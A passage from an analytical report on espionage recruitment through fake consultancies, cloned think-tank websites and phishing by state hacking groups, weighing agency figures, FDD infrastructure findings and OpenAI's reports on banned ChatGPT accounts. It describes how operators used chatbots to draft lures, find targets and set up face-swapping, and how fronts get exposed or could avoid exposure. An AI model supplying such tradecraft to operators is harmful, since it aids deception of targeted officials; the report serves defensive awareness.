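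A more recent figure is five times as large. "We get 30,000 suspicious contacts a year," a DCSA official named Redding said in Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*. He said the agency distils these into 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity, which is 13 to 17 per cent of the number of contacts.

The 30,000 figure counts everything that comes in, while the 6,026 figure counts only what had passed the analysts' test. Redding's 4,000 to 5,000 is a closer equivalent to the 6,026 and would suggest no rise, but that comparison is also unreliable because "credible" may be a stricter standard than an even chance.

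The latest breakdown by method comes from DCSA (2026), in a press release about its 2025 report:

- Résumés sent to contractors made up 28 per cent of reported collection attempts.
- "Exploitation of experts", meaning paid consultations and requests to subject specialists, made up 21 per cent.
- Exploitation of business activities, such as partnerships and supplier relationships, made up 16 per cent.

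The release does not itemize the remaining 35 per cent. Older DCSA reports used categories such as requests for information and academic solicitation, so comparing years requires checking that the categories match. Email was the channel in 32 per cent of incidents, and 43 per cent involved entities from East Asia and the Pacific. The regional figure doesn't identify a government, and a sender's location doesn't establish that an intelligence service was behind the message.

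Outreach like an expert network's would fall into the second category. In the résumé cases, a stranger instead applies to the company for a job, and the worry is that a contractor will hire the applicant or reveal something during the interview. But foreign graduates also apply to American aerospace firms because they want to work on aircraft. DCSA does not specify in the release whether its percentages cover all the reports or only the credible ones. If they cover all of them, many of the résumés probably came from people who wanted a job.

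DCSA announced an awareness campaign along with these results and urged contractors to file more reports. If the campaign works, next year's total will rise even if foreign services send the same number of messages.

### Two warnings without totals

MI5 gave no total in its November 2025 alert to Parliament, but it named two headhunters, Amanda Qiu of BR-YR Executive Search and Shirly Shen, according to Elliott in *Revealed*. MI5 added that similar profiles were acting as fronts for espionage. The alert was meant for parliamentary staff, but PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* reports that Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the same operation had also targeted economists, think-tank consultants and government officials.

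Ministers had political reason to welcome the alert, because it let the government show that it was doing something. According to City AM's *China threat policy questioned amid urgent MI5 warnings*, prosecutors had recently dropped a prominent spying case after ministers would not confirm that China met the legal threshold of a national security threat. This doesn't count against the accusation itself, which MI5 had to be ready to defend after naming two people.

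In April 2025, the American National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned a wider audience, all current and former federal employees, that foreign intelligence entities, "particularly those in China", were posing as consulting firms, corporate headhunters and think tanks. The notice came out during mass layoffs, and Nextgov's *China is trying to recruit current and former feds, intelligence document warns* (2025) called it one of the first public acknowledgements that adversaries were exploiting the layoffs.

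The notice refers to people "seeking new employment" and advises agencies to plan departures carefully and give departing staff easy access to mental health, financial and career support. Nextgov's reading is therefore reasonable, but the notice does not mention the layoffs or provide evidence that approaches increased after they began.

Its list of warning signs includes unusually high pay for remote or flexible work, heavy praise, talk of a limited or exclusive opportunity, a recruiter who replies too eagerly, and a hiring and payment cycle of a few weeks instead of several months. Federal hiring often takes months, but a small consultancy that needs a report can hire someone within days, so the last sign might make most private employers look suspicious to a longtime government employee.

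### Beijing's denials and its own accusations

China has consistently rejected these accusations. It denied the German claim on 11 December 2017, a day after BfV made it, according to DW's *China denies it 'targets Germany's influencers'* (2017). The Chinese Embassy in London called the November 2025 alert "pure fabrication and malicious slander". Beijing responded similarly to the alert about university research.

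The reply to the Five Eyes bulletin of June 2026 went further. A foreign ministry spokesperson told The Record that the Five Eyes were the world's largest intelligence network and engaged in "unscrupulous espionage" around the globe. The spokesperson accused the British government of staging a show of "thief crying catch thief".

In these replies, the officials reject the whole accusation without discussing particular profiles or companies. The denials are weak evidence either way, because a government would deny such an operation whether or not it ran one. The countercharge has some substance, since the CIA's conferences for Iranian scientists relied on a similar deception, but Western spying doesn't make the accusations against China less likely to be true.

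The Chinese Ministry of State Security also issues warnings. It opened an account on the messaging platform WeChat in 2023 to publicize its efforts against spies, and in January 2024 it accused MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, of recruiting a foreign consultant to spy on China, according to The Guardian's *‘Countries are now forced to confront it’*.

In May 2023 Chinese authorities raided offices of Capvision, one of the country's best-known expert networks. State television accused the firm of accepting projects from foreign companies with close ties to governments, militaries and intelligence agencies, and of paying Chinese specialists for sensitive information. Western agencies have nearly the same fears about consultancies that turn out to work for Beijing.

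Capvision was a real business, and a Western fund that wanted to understand the Chinese market had good reasons to use it. A Chinese engineer who took one of its calls could not easily tell whether the client was such a fund or somebody else. Outsiders can't tell from a television broadcast whether the Chinese authorities found real espionage or treated ordinary market research as espionage. The same caution ought to apply to a press release from MI5 or DCSA.

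### How far to trust the totals

German, French, British and American officials have all described large numbers of approaches, and court proceedings showed that Mallory's and Yeo's cases involved the methods the agencies warn about. Even though the counts may include mistakes that allies passed on to one another, approaches to people with useful access are almost certainly common, probably in the thousands a year across these countries.

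Security agencies gain from publicizing the threat, since a warning with a large number attracts more attention and public fear may help their budgets. MI5 released its 2021 figure to launch the Think Before You Link campaign, and its 2023 figure at a rare public appearance by the Five Eyes security chiefs in California. Agencies also have a reason to withhold details that could reveal how they detect fake profiles.

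The German and British services both said their totals were probably too low. That is very likely true, but the totals could also include contacts that were not hostile.

The approaches that agencies find may also be the clumsiest. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA officer, collected 595 known cases of Chinese espionage and told The China Project that 37 per cent of them showed no tradecraft, the techniques spies use to avoid detection. A careful operator who writes to 20 people under a convincing false identity would add little, perhaps nothing, to official counts.

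Nobody has published how many of the people approached replied, or how many replies led to anything. Aaltola concedes that the effectiveness of mass recruitment is difficult to evaluate, but argues that it must have been successful from China's point of view because it continues. This is a weak inference, because messages take little effort to send and an intelligence service might keep sending them so that its officers can meet quotas. Eftimiades better explains why a low yield wouldn't matter, saying that China's services are "throwing numbers at the problem" and that one spy inside an intelligence service can cripple it.

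Attribution is the hardest part for an outsider to check. The public could examine the eight accounts that BfV published. One was "Laeticia Chen", supposedly a manager at the China Center of International Politics and Economy, which had its own web presence. A journalist might establish that no such manager exists, but finding out who invented her takes much more. Fraudsters also pose as recruiters, as MI5's own advisers said when they launched the 2021 campaign. Civil Service World attributes the 10,000 British cases to "malicious profiles", which could include criminals, while the BBC attributes them to hostile states.

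The agencies may have informants or intercepted messages that settle the question, but they would be unlikely to disclose either. Nobody outside government has been able to test the evidence behind the tens of thousands of contacts in the totals the way juries tested the evidence against Mallory and Xu.

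## Cover companies traced through their websites, their targets and their chatbot logs

Outsiders can check more of the evidence when a cover company has a website. A site needs a registered name, a host and usually an email service, and these leave records that researchers can look up years later. The records don't show why somebody built the site. For one firm, Nimbus Hub, the evidence made public also includes requests that its apparent operators typed into ChatGPT and recorded phone calls between a man who said he worked there and a US congressional aide.

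### Five companies on one server

Researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) first noticed RiverMerge Strategies while searching LinkedIn for jobs in geopolitical risk. The company claimed to have offices in Colorado and Singapore. It advertised for people with government experience, recruiters with good contacts in Washington, an investigative journalist and an analyst to document human rights abuses. In a May memo, FDD (2025) connected RiverMerge to four other companies: Dustrategy, Tsubasa Insight, Wavemax Innov and a Chinese firm, Smiao Intelligence.

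The best link between the five companies is a single server that hosted all their websites from 7 December 2024 to 14 March 2025. FDD found no unrelated sites on it. Shared hosting can be traced because every website's name points to a numerical address that identifies the computer hosting it. Some security companies archive these pairings, known as passive DNS data, so a researcher can find out which computer hosted a site a year ago and what else it hosted then.

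Unrelated businesses often rent space on the same server, so a shared address often doesn't show a connection. But when the only five sites on a server belong to firms supposedly in the United States, Japan, Singapore and China, one customer almost certainly controls them all. The Chinese company Tencent owned the server, but that matters much less because it rents servers to all sorts of customers.

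Four of the five sites also shared a security certificate, the digital file a browser uses to set up an encrypted connection. Visitors who opened the encrypted version of the Smiao, Tsubasa or Wavemax site saw Dustrategy's pages instead. FDD counts both facts as further evidence of a single owner. But both would occur if somebody had set up encryption only for Dustrategy and the server sent the same certificate and pages to everyone. They are therefore probably side effects of the shared server, and add less evidence of a single owner than they seem to.

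The email records are more independent evidence. All but one of the companies used Chengmail, a Chinese provider that gets a fraction of the traffic of the big Chinese services. A consultancy in Colorado or Japan would have little reason to choose it. RiverMerge and Tsubasa moved to another provider during 2024, perhaps to hide the connection with China. RiverMerge also once listed the same phone number as another website affiliated with Smiao.

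An error message on Dustrategy's site linked the company to Smiao. When the site failed to load some of its content, it displayed the name of the missing database table, "tp_smiao". That name is hard to explain unless Smiao, or somebody using its files, built the site. FDD dates the message to 19 March 2024 but says Dustrategy's domain name was registered six days later, so one of the dates is presumably wrong.

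The websites suggest that the companies weren't genuine, whoever ran them. Wavemax presented itself as a non-profit research organization in Singapore, but its site was copied from a roofing company in New Jersey and used a sentence from RAND, an American research institute, to describe its independence. Dustrategy's pages came partly from a staffing company and Tsubasa's from a Japanese life sciences consultancy. RiverMerge listed clients whose names and logos came from sample designs on sites such as Pinterest. Invented clients are stronger evidence of a fake company than a half-finished website, which honest small firms sometimes have too.

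Company registers are of limited help. FDD found no record of Tsubasa in Japan or Wavemax in Singapore. But somebody had registered a RiverMerge Strategies LLC in Colorado in June 2024, about a month after registering the website's domain name, and a Dustrategy LLC exists in Denver.

The weakest evidence in the memo comes from ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector, which rated RiverMerge's short articles on world affairs as highly likely to be AI-generated. Such detectors misjudge human writing too often to be reliable on their own. Even a correct rating would prove little, because many genuine consultancies also use AI to write their website content.

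### Who wanted the websites

Smiao appears to be a real company. It offered web development, digital marketing and trademark registration, and a company with the same name as its apparent parent has existed in China since 2012. The technical evidence makes it nearly certain that one party ran all five sites, and likely that this party was connected with Smiao. But Smiao may have built the sites for a client, whom this evidence can't identify.

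FDD concluded that one or more people associated with Smiao probably created the network "for intelligence purposes". The evidence for that purpose is mainly the network's resemblance to Yeo's fake consultancy and similar operations. Identity thieves also post fake jobs to collect résumés, but they would take anybody's and wouldn't need to advertise for an analyst of human rights abuses. The advertisements fit a private company selling political research to Chinese clients nearly as well as they fit an intelligence service, and such a company might have the intelligence service as a client.

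Smiao's website went offline in March 2025, while Reuters was reviewing FDD's findings. Someone may have been trying to hide evidence, though an innocent web developer might also take down its site after hearing about an espionage investigation. FDD is not a neutral party, since it wants the US government to impose consequences on Beijing for such operations. But anyone with the right tools can check the same hosting records, so FDD's views are more likely to affect what it infers from the links than the links themselves.

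Dustrategy, supposedly a headhunting firm, had listed "case studies" on its site for a networking specialist, a geopolitical risk analyst and an AI researcher. They had disappeared by 18 March 2025. Max Lesser, the FDD analyst who uncovered the network, told reporters that it was targeting "former government employees and AI researchers" (The Japan Times, 2025). The case study is weak evidence that the network targeted AI researchers. Part of the site was copied from a staffing company, and the placement may have been invented only to make the firm look busy. The advertisements FDD describes were for policy, research and recruiting jobs. It would be unsurprising if the operators also wanted AI researchers, but FDD's memo doesn't establish that they approached any.

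### A chief executive named John Doe

FDD found an older network while investigating the Smiao sites. In a September memo, FDD (2025) described three supposed firms: Foresight and Strategy, International Affairs Review and the Institute of International Studies. They shared an email server that nobody else used, and somebody in China had registered all three names between December 2021 and February 2022. Each site also displayed a QR code that led only back to its own homepage. The code has no obvious purpose, so separate web designers are unlikely to have added it independently.

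The operators took little care. Foresight and Strategy's chief executive was "John Doe", and the Institute had a partner named "James Doe". The partners' portraits came from website templates, and the image file names began with "law-firm" although the Institute claimed to be a geopolitical consultancy. An applicant could have noticed some of this without special tools.

FDD left one site out of the core network, even though its front page and menus were almost the same as International Affairs Review's and it listed the same apparently invented executives. The site ran on different software and shared no servers with the others, and its code named an author in Beijing. FDD thinks a coordinated effort is more plausible than one fake firm plagiarizing another, but calls the connection unclear. Requiring more than matching content is sensible because anyone can copy a page, whereas sharing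 a private server requires access to it.

Foresight and Strategy was still advertising in June 2025. FDD argues that the network's long life indicates some return on the investment. That inference is as weak as Aaltola's about mass recruitment, since a few websites cost very little to maintain. FDD could not tell whether the operators had reached any former US officials. Reporters at the trade publication Nextgov/FCW (2025) could not determine whether the sites had a direct link to the Chinese government. A Chinese embassy spokesperson said they were not familiar with the sites.

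Late in 2025, after FDD and Nextgov/FCW had exposed Foresight and Strategy, a man calling himself Keven Lee from the firm contacted a former senior State Department officer. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* reports that, after an online job interview, a supposed executive emailed the officer to request a 1,000-word brief on US policy towards Venezuela, drawing on conversations with colleagues from the State Department. The officer grew suspicious of the request and later told the story anonymously to warn others.

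Most of this looks like normal consulting. The United States was striking boats off the Venezuelan coast at the time, and many businesses would have liked to know what it planned next. The instruction to use colleagues' conversations sets the request apart. An honest client might hope that a former official still hears things, but would probably not ask for that information in writing as part of a trial assignment.

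The approach also shows that somebody behind the Foresight sites was interviewing people and commissioning work, which the website records could not establish. Nextgov/FCW calls it the first public case in which the network is confirmed to have sought out a former US official for sensitive information. The approach doesn't prove who the client was, and the former officer had not independently concluded that the firm was Chinese.

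### More than a hundred domains

FDD's *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026) reports that FDD's researchers exposed over 100 suspicious domains in November 2025. Shared infrastructure, including web hosting servers, linked the sites, which appeared to target people in several countries. The strength of these links depends heavily on whether the servers were private, like Smiao's, or open to other customers, which the report does not specify. There may also be fewer firms than domains, because one firm can own several.

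A year later, International Business Times' *FBI Shut Down 13 Suspected Chinese Spy Websites* (2026) and other news reports described more than 100 sites. Some of these may also be in this set, so adding the two totals could count them twice. CNN examined suspicious sites and interviewed 12 people whom the operators had contacted, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The targets included journalists, trade consultants, and current and former officials. Twelve interviews are too few to estimate how often the approaches work, but they are more than any of FDD's website investigations produced.

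The next discovery began on 30 June 2026, when Bill Hayton, a China specialist, asked on social media whether a Singapore advisory firm approaching Western security analysts might be an intelligence front. FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) links that firm's site to two near-copies with almost the same hosting and registration patterns. None of the three sites mentioned the others.

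A fourth site shared only some of these technical features but had clearer signs of fabrication:

- It gave a UK charity number that belongs to an unrelated London charity.
- Its London and Washington phone numbers are ones that regulators reserve for film, television and advertising.
- It listed "recent" publications with dates months in the future.
- Its staff page contained a job title in simplified Chinese, apparently by mistake.

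All four sites dated from 2026, and their operators had built them with Lovable, an AI website builder. Many people use Lovable, so this is weak evidence that the sites are connected, but it may help explain how quickly new firms appear. FDD acknowledges that the evidence does not concretely tie these sites to Chinese intelligence, but infers that Beijing is probably continuing the tactic.

An AI website builder will not produce a roofer's page with a think tank's name on it, so some of the mistakes that exposed Wavemax may become rarer. Operators can still give these tools false information, as the false charity number shows. Shared servers will remain useful to investigators as long as operators reuse them. If an operator rents separate hosting for each firm and never repeats a phone number or a design, researchers who find one odd website will have nothing to connect it to.

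### Nimbus Hub from three sides

Nimbus Hub presented itself as a consultancy in Hong Kong. Its site was online by May 2025, and FDD identified it that November as part of the network of over 100 domains. Like most of the others, it would be only a suspicious site linked to other suspicious sites if this were the only finding.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a small set of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. Their users were drafting emails in the names of Nimbus Hub employees. The drafts offered paid consultations to US state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance.

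The users told ChatGPT to tailor each email by citing the recipient's public-sector background as proof of a perfect fit. One user uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of an American in Shanghai and asked for a message based on that person's career. The drafts described a flexible, well-paid online role with bonuses, included very little about the work itself, and proposed moving quickly to a video call on WhatsApp, Zoom or Teams.

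Other requests were about finding people. The users asked for the locations of federal offices, a ranking of states by concentration of federal agencies and officials, and websites where American economists and finance professionals look for work. They also asked about hosts at Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, including their past interviews and interests. ChatGPT answered from public sources, and a search engine would have found much of the same material more slowly.

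One user wanted help installing FaceFusion, a program that can swap a face in live video. The user claimed to be a novice programmer, asked for simple instructions and uploaded the computer's hardware details. OpenAI does not report that anyone used the program on a call. If the installation succeeded, a target who asked for a video call to check that the recruiter was real could have seen a swapped face.

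OpenAI's reasons for placing the users in mainland China vary in strength. The users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, which the mainland uses and Hong Kong generally does not. This is some evidence, although many people from the mainland live in Hong Kong. The users were active during mainland business hours, but Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore share the same time zone. They also used VPNs, which hide a user's location, as anyone in mainland China would have to because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there. OpenAI may have better evidence that it chose not to publish.

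OpenAI was also careful about motive, describing "a possible intention for adversarial recruitment" and conceding that some of the requests resembled ordinary recruiting. FDD's summary three months later is firmer and links Nimbus Hub to operations "tied to Chinese intelligence activity". FDD may be right, but readers of its summary would not know how tentative OpenAI had been.

The third view comes from a target, an aide on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. On 17 December 2025, the aide received an email from a man who signed himself Chris Chen of NimbusHub Strategic Consulting. The sender's Gmail account spelled the first name "Kris". The New York Times (2026) obtained transcripts and some recordings of the calls that followed and published its account on 9 May.

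Chen offered $10,000 for a three-month trial, with a call every other week about the committee's work and US policy on China. That comes to about $1,500 for each of six or seven calls, roughly five times the top hourly rate in the message Lisenbee received. Chen also repeatedly promised $2,000 in advance.

The aide reported the email to his superiors, and the committee's Republican staff decided that he should keep talking. The aide replied that he would like to expand his advisory work, and for about two months they recorded what Chen wanted. Many of Chen's questions were ones a trading company might ask, about manufacturing in Vietnam and Mexico, Venezuelan oil, and whether China would keep its promise to buy American soybeans. On Chinese controls over rare-earth minerals, Chen asked, "do you guys have a plan B?" He also reacted with "Wow. Wow." when he established that the aide worked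 for the committee's chairman.

A commodities trader could profit from nearly all of those answers, so the questions don't prove espionage. Chen's interest in how close the aide was to the chairman is more suggestive, and so is his choice of target. A trader who wanted to understand US policy on China could hire a former official or a Washington lobbyist. A serving aide on the committee that investigates China's government would be an odd person for a legitimate business to approach.

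Chen's questions about Venezuela began days after US forces captured its president in January 2026. Foresight and Strategy had asked the former diplomat about Venezuela weeks earlier. One office may have been distributing the questions, as Yeo suspected in his own case. But Venezuela was in the news everywhere, so two unconnected clients could easily have had the same idea.

Other details make it very unlikely that Nimbus Hub was a working consultancy. Its website contained the Latin filler text that designers use in unfinished pages. A Times reporter visited its Hong Kong address, where the building's directory listed 94 tenants but not Nimbus Hub, and the women at the front desk had never heard of it. The committee concluded that Chen was probably a Chinese intelligence officer or a contractor. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy said such claims had no factual basis.

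The House Select Committee on China had its own interest in the story, since its purpose is to draw attention to threats from China. Its *Moolenaar* (2026) reprints part of the Times article beneath a statement by the chairman, John Moolenaar, that the committee is a high-priority target. But Chen didn't know that anyone was recording him, and the transcripts preserve his own words, so they are better evidence of what he wanted than an agency's description would be.

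In late February the aide ended the contact, citing an internal ethics decision, before Chen had paid him anything. Chen wrote again a few days later to propose a way around the problem, but the aide didn't answer. By then the committee had referred the matter to the FBI, which would not tell the Times whether it had opened an investigation.

The three views fit together, but more loosely than the shared name suggests. OpenAI's users were writing to state officials and analysts, and no published evidence ties ChatGPT to any message the aide received. OpenAI called the firm "Nimbus Hub Consulting" and noted in February that its homepage was offline. The Times used a longer name and described the website in May as though readers could still visit it. Its reporter may have relied on an archived copy, or the operators may have put up another site. Even so, a single organization is far more likely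 than two groups independently inventing the same consultancy.

The recruiting continued after FDD identified the website, and Chen first wrote to the aide about a month later. Foresight and Strategy had also kept recruiting after its exposure. FDD mentions a Russian operation whose operators replaced fake news sites less than 24 hours after the US government disrupted them. Most people who receive a consulting offer will never have seen FDD's findings, and searching for the firm's name helps only if the operators keep using that name.

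### Fronts by their operators' own description

OpenAI had to infer what the users in the Nimbus Hub case were doing, but users in an earlier case told ChatGPT that they were working under fronts for collecting and analysing intelligence. OpenAI's case study *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (June 2025) describes a small network of accounts that also wrote in Chinese during mainland Chinese business hours. Its users worked under the names Focus Lens News, BrightWave Media Europe and Visionary Advisory Group (VAG).

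The first two names suggested media organizations. Focus Lens News claimed to be an independent European outlet, and its X account had 17,000 followers. The account was created under a different name in 2014, posted for three days and then went silent until 2024. OpenAI considers this typical of an account that someone has taken over, so its age and follower count would have falsely reassured a journalist or researcher who checked them.

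VAG posed as a geopolitical consultancy in Turkey. Its operators used ChatGPT to translate instructions offering $2,000 an hour for an interview about US economic and financial policy. They also translated offers to pay for classified documents. OpenAI doesn't know who the intended recipients were, and the two requests might have reached different people, or the same person at different times. Some messages appeared on X as public replies to journalists and researchers. Others read like private messages, which OpenAI could not find online.

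The website had Turkish and English versions. Its only Chinese text was "contact us" in the English menu, written in traditional characters. These are more common in Taiwan and Hong Kong, so they are not much help in locating the operators.

The users' description of the firms is better evidence of purpose than anything in the website investigations, because they had little reason to make it up for a chatbot. But it is unconfirmed, and some of their texts resembled marketing material for influence operations, including claims OpenAI could not verify about finding influential voices with machine learning. A contractor seeking government business might call an unsuccessful media site an intelligence front to impress a client.

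The same users also drafted correspondence to a US senator about a nomination and asked about hacking tools, with questions basic enough to suggest little expertise. They do not look like people who would patiently recruit someone over several years, as Yeo's handlers did, though they may have been drafting for someone who would.

### What the operators used AI for

The chatbot logs show operators using AI mainly for office work. They translated messages from Chinese, tailored invitations to particular recipients, wrote biographies and posts for invented people, and looked up where suitable targets might be. The operators behind the July 2026 sites also used it to build websites. These kinds of work are not new. Yeo picked his targets by hand, and the people behind the Foresight sites wrote their own text in poor English. FDD found no sign that the Foresight operators had used AI, yet they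 got a former senior diplomat as far as a job interview.

Chatbots probably reduce the work each approach requires. Somebody who reads English slowly can now turn a LinkedIn profile into a fluent, specific invitation within minutes, so recipients can no longer count on awkward English to expose a false recruiter. FDD's claim that AI can expand the scale and efficiency of such campaigns is reasonable, but neither OpenAI case shows how many more messages the operators sent, and both involved a small number of accounts.

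OpenAI did not report that anyone was using AI to conduct conversations with potential sources. Judging by his impatience and his "Wow", Chen was probably a person, perhaps working from notes. But criminals have automated such conversations. In the same February report, OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, in which a chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist before passing men on to others on Telegram. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. Recruiters could use the same method, although an analyst who expects a serious client might be harder to keep interested than someone looking for a date.

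In the report, OpenAI also compared the scams and influence operations it had disrupted and found that using AI-generated content did not appear to determine which succeeded. Targeted advertisements and the popularity of the accounts that posted the material mattered more. For recruiters, a well-placed job advertisement might similarly help more than better prose.

OpenAI found no evidence that any of the Nimbus Hub users' targets had replied, and it could not determine whether the users had sent the emails. But OpenAI can't see what users do with a draft outside ChatGPT, and it sees a reply only if the user pastes it in. At least one person, the congressional aide, did answer a Nimbus Hub message, and the firm's representative then talked to him for two months. If the same group was responsible, it had a long exchange with a target that left no sign in OpenAI's records.

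OpenAI also sees only what people do with its own models. Its February report describes users who moved between AI systems, including one who asked ChatGPT to edit an image apparently made with Google's Gemini. Another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it. The same user described operations that ran Chinese AI models on the operators' own computers, where no outside company can monitor the requests.

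Operators who reveal less to ChatGPT are also harder to identify. The VAG users called their firms intelligence fronts, and the Nimbus Hub users asked for subject lines with "subtle psychological cues". Someone who asks only for a polite English version of a consulting offer looks like an ordinary consultant. Like the agencies' counts, the published cases probably overrepresent careless operators, and bans may teach other operators what to leave out of their prompts.

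## Fake research and interview requests from hacking groups

The recruiters behind Nimbus Hub wanted a source who would keep talking. Hackers who work for governments more often want a password or access to a computer, which they can get by posing as a scholar, editor or journalist and sending a polite request. Some only ask for an expert's opinion and never send anything harmful.

### Questions without a link

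The best documented examples come from Kimsuky, a North Korean group that supports the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence agency. Security companies use different names for the group, including TA427, APT43, Thallium and Emerald Sleet.

In October 2022, Daniel DePetris, an American foreign affairs analyst, received an email commissioning an article. It appeared to come from the director of 38 North, a think tank that studies North Korea. Protothema's *North Korean cyber spies deploy new tactic* reports that the sender was a suspected North Korean spy. DePetris contacted the real director, Jenny Town, with follow-up questions. He learned that she had made no request and was also a target, according to SC Magazine.

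Tech Monitor reports that a few weeks later, hackers impersonating DePetris offered other researchers $300 to review a manuscript on North Korea's nuclear programme and asked them to recommend further reviewers. Peer reviewers routinely get this request, but here the answers would have given the hackers a list of specialists and the name of a colleague each one trusted.

A 2023 government advisory described the same group posing as South Korean scholars and asking think-tank researchers to complete a survey or an email interview. According to Security Affairs' summary, the hackers wrote again after a few days if a target didn't reply, which honest survey researchers also do.

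The strongest evidence that Kimsuky sometimes wants only an expert's opinion comes from Proofpoint, a security company that filters its customers' email. Its report *From Social Engineering to DMARC Abuse*, which covers January 2023 to March 2024, describes exchanges that lasted weeks or months. The hackers asked foreign policy experts to give their views, by email or in a formal paper, on sanctions, nuclear disarmament and American policy towards South Korea. They rarely sent malware or a fake login page, and never until several messages had passed. Proofpoint thinks the opinions may have met North Korea's needs without any hacking.

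That conclusion is rightly cautious. The same researchers noticed that Kimsuky moved conversations between a target's work and personal email, probably to avoid corporate security. Proofpoint would not see a harmful link sent to a personal account, so malware may have been more common than its records show. An exchange that ended without a link might also have been an attack that the hackers abandoned because they lost interest or grew suspicious.

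Still, the questions make sense as intelligence collection. North Korean diplomats preparing for talks would like to know how American specialists expect Washington to react. Specialists publish much of this, but an expert who believes a colleague is asking may speak more frankly and will answer the exact question.

Checking the sender's address did not always expose a fake. Many organizations had not told receiving mail servers to reject messages that forged their domain, so from December 2023 Kimsuky could send emails that appeared to come from a think tank's real address. Replies went to a free email account in the impersonated sender's name. In other cases the group registered lookalike domains, such as one that imitated the publication NK News with two v's in place of the w.

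### A link after the reply

More often, investigators know about the exchange because it ended in an attack. *North Korean hackers target Ukrainian experts for possible intelligence on Russia's war* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two recent approaches by Kimsuky. In one, in August 2026, the hackers posed as the hosts of a real cybersecurity conference in Seoul and invited a Ukrainian security specialist to speak. The message gave genuine details of the conference, offered to pay for travel and a hotel, and encouraged a reply. It contained no link or attachment.

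In the other approach, hackers posing as a European policy researcher asked an expert for feedback on a report about military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. After the expert answered, the hackers sent a link to a malicious file disguised as research material.

In *Kimsuky’s Operation GitPower Targeting Ukraine Behind the Front Lines of Russia’s War*, the South Korean security company Genians calls the messages "designed to elicit replies". It believes that North Korea, which has sent troops to fight for Russia, may want to know about its own losses, its captured soldiers and Ukraine's talks with South Korea. Most of the attacks Genians observed failed.

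Hackers benefit from waiting for a reply before sending a malicious link. Security software finds nothing to block in the first email, and the reply confirms that the account is active and its owner is interested. The expert then expects a document, so a link to one no longer looks strange.

APT37, another North Korean group, has used conferences more directly as bait. In 2025 Genians documented a fake invitation to a national security conference. *'학술 자료집'인 줄 알았는데…북한 추정 해킹이었다* (권, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, describes a July 2026 attack in which hackers, probably from APT37, sent researchers and policy staff the proceedings of a real academic conference. Malware ran in the background while victims read the proceedings they had been promised.

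Iranian hackers have used fake research and interview requests for years. The names Charming Kitten, TA453, APT42 and Mint Sandstorm refer to the same group or to overlapping ones, depending on the security company. Dawn's *Iran-linked hackers pose as journalists in email scam* describes a crude early version from around the start of 2020, when hackers impersonated the journalist Farnaz Fassihi and told their target to enter his Google password to see the interview questions. Iran's government rejected the accusation. The Jerusalem Post reported that the group later posed as British scholars, and CyberScoop reported that it also later invited specialists on Iran to contribute to an Atlantic Council report.

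By 2024 the approaches involved more preparation. Dark Reading (2024) reported that the hackers had built a fake webinar platform to catch Middle East policy experts. According to The Record, the security company Mandiant found them posing as journalists and event organizers and keeping up a correspondence that included some legitimate documents. They also impersonated the Aspen Institute and the Washington Institute without hacking either, so neither would have found a break-in that might have prompted a warning.

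Proofpoint's *Crossed wires* (2025), the best account of a recent Iranian exchange, begins in June 2025, when somebody using a Gmail address and the name "Suzzane Maloney" wrote to more than 20 people at one American think tank. The real Suzanne Maloney is an Iran specialist who directs foreign policy research at the Brookings Institution. The sender proposed working together on the prospects for social reform in Iran, even to people who worked on global health or advanced technology.

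When one recipient replied, the hacker insisted on verifying that person's identity first. This probably made the exchange feel safer, because people don't expect an impostor to ask for proof. The hacker then arranged a meeting and sent a link, supposedly to documents for it, that opened a fake Microsoft login page. When the target objected, the hacker offered the files without a password. One of the files installed software for controlling a computer remotely.

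Some groups now spend longer talking to their targets. In a campaign that the security company KELA attributes to APT42, hackers invite senior defence and government officials to conferences or meetings, then chat with them on WhatsApp for days or weeks before sending malware. Experts on such operations can be fooled too. Citizen Lab's *Same Sea, New Phish* (2025) describes how Keir Giles, who studies Russian information operations, created special passwords for his own accounts and sent them to an attacker. These passwords let a program open an account without the usual second login check.

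### Fake journalists and fake whistleblowers

Chinese hacking groups have targeted journalists and used journalists' names to reach other people. *Tall Tales* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2026) follows two of these groups for about a year. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, produced it in collaboration with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Many of the attacks began after ICIJ published China Targets, its April 2025 investigation of how China pursues critics abroad.

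The larger group, which Citizen Lab calls GLITTER CARP, went after Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists. It wanted their email passwords. Several recipients took sensible precautions that did not settle the matter:

- Mehmet Tohti, a Uyghur-Canadian activist, got a request to preview a documentary. He confirmed that the film company named in the link existed and clicked. He became suspicious only when the page wanted his Google login, and closed it.
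- An employee of the Uyghur Human Rights Project received a Signal message from a supposed ICIJ journalist, and asked the sender to write by email as a check. The hackers simply did so, then went back to Signal with a link to "interview questions".
- When staff at Watchout, a Taiwanese media organization, ignored a link, the hackers sent them copies of ICIJ's web pages. The copies were identical to the originals except for the contact address.

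Tohti established that a company existed, but not that it had written to him. The Uyghur Human Rights Project employee chose to use email but let the sender choose the address, so the email that arrived proved only that the sender had an email account. Writing to an address listed on ICIJ's website would have tested the sender's identity, much as DePetris's message to Town did.

The smaller group, SEQUIN CARP, put more work into its personas. On 4 June 2025 the Chinese news site Caixin reported that a Beijing court assistant named Bin Bai had fled to Japan, accused of stealing up to 300 million yuan. On 17 June an X account in his name said he was innocent. Three days later Scilla Alecci, who had coordinated China Targets, received an email from "Bin Bai" with a link to documents that supposedly proved it.

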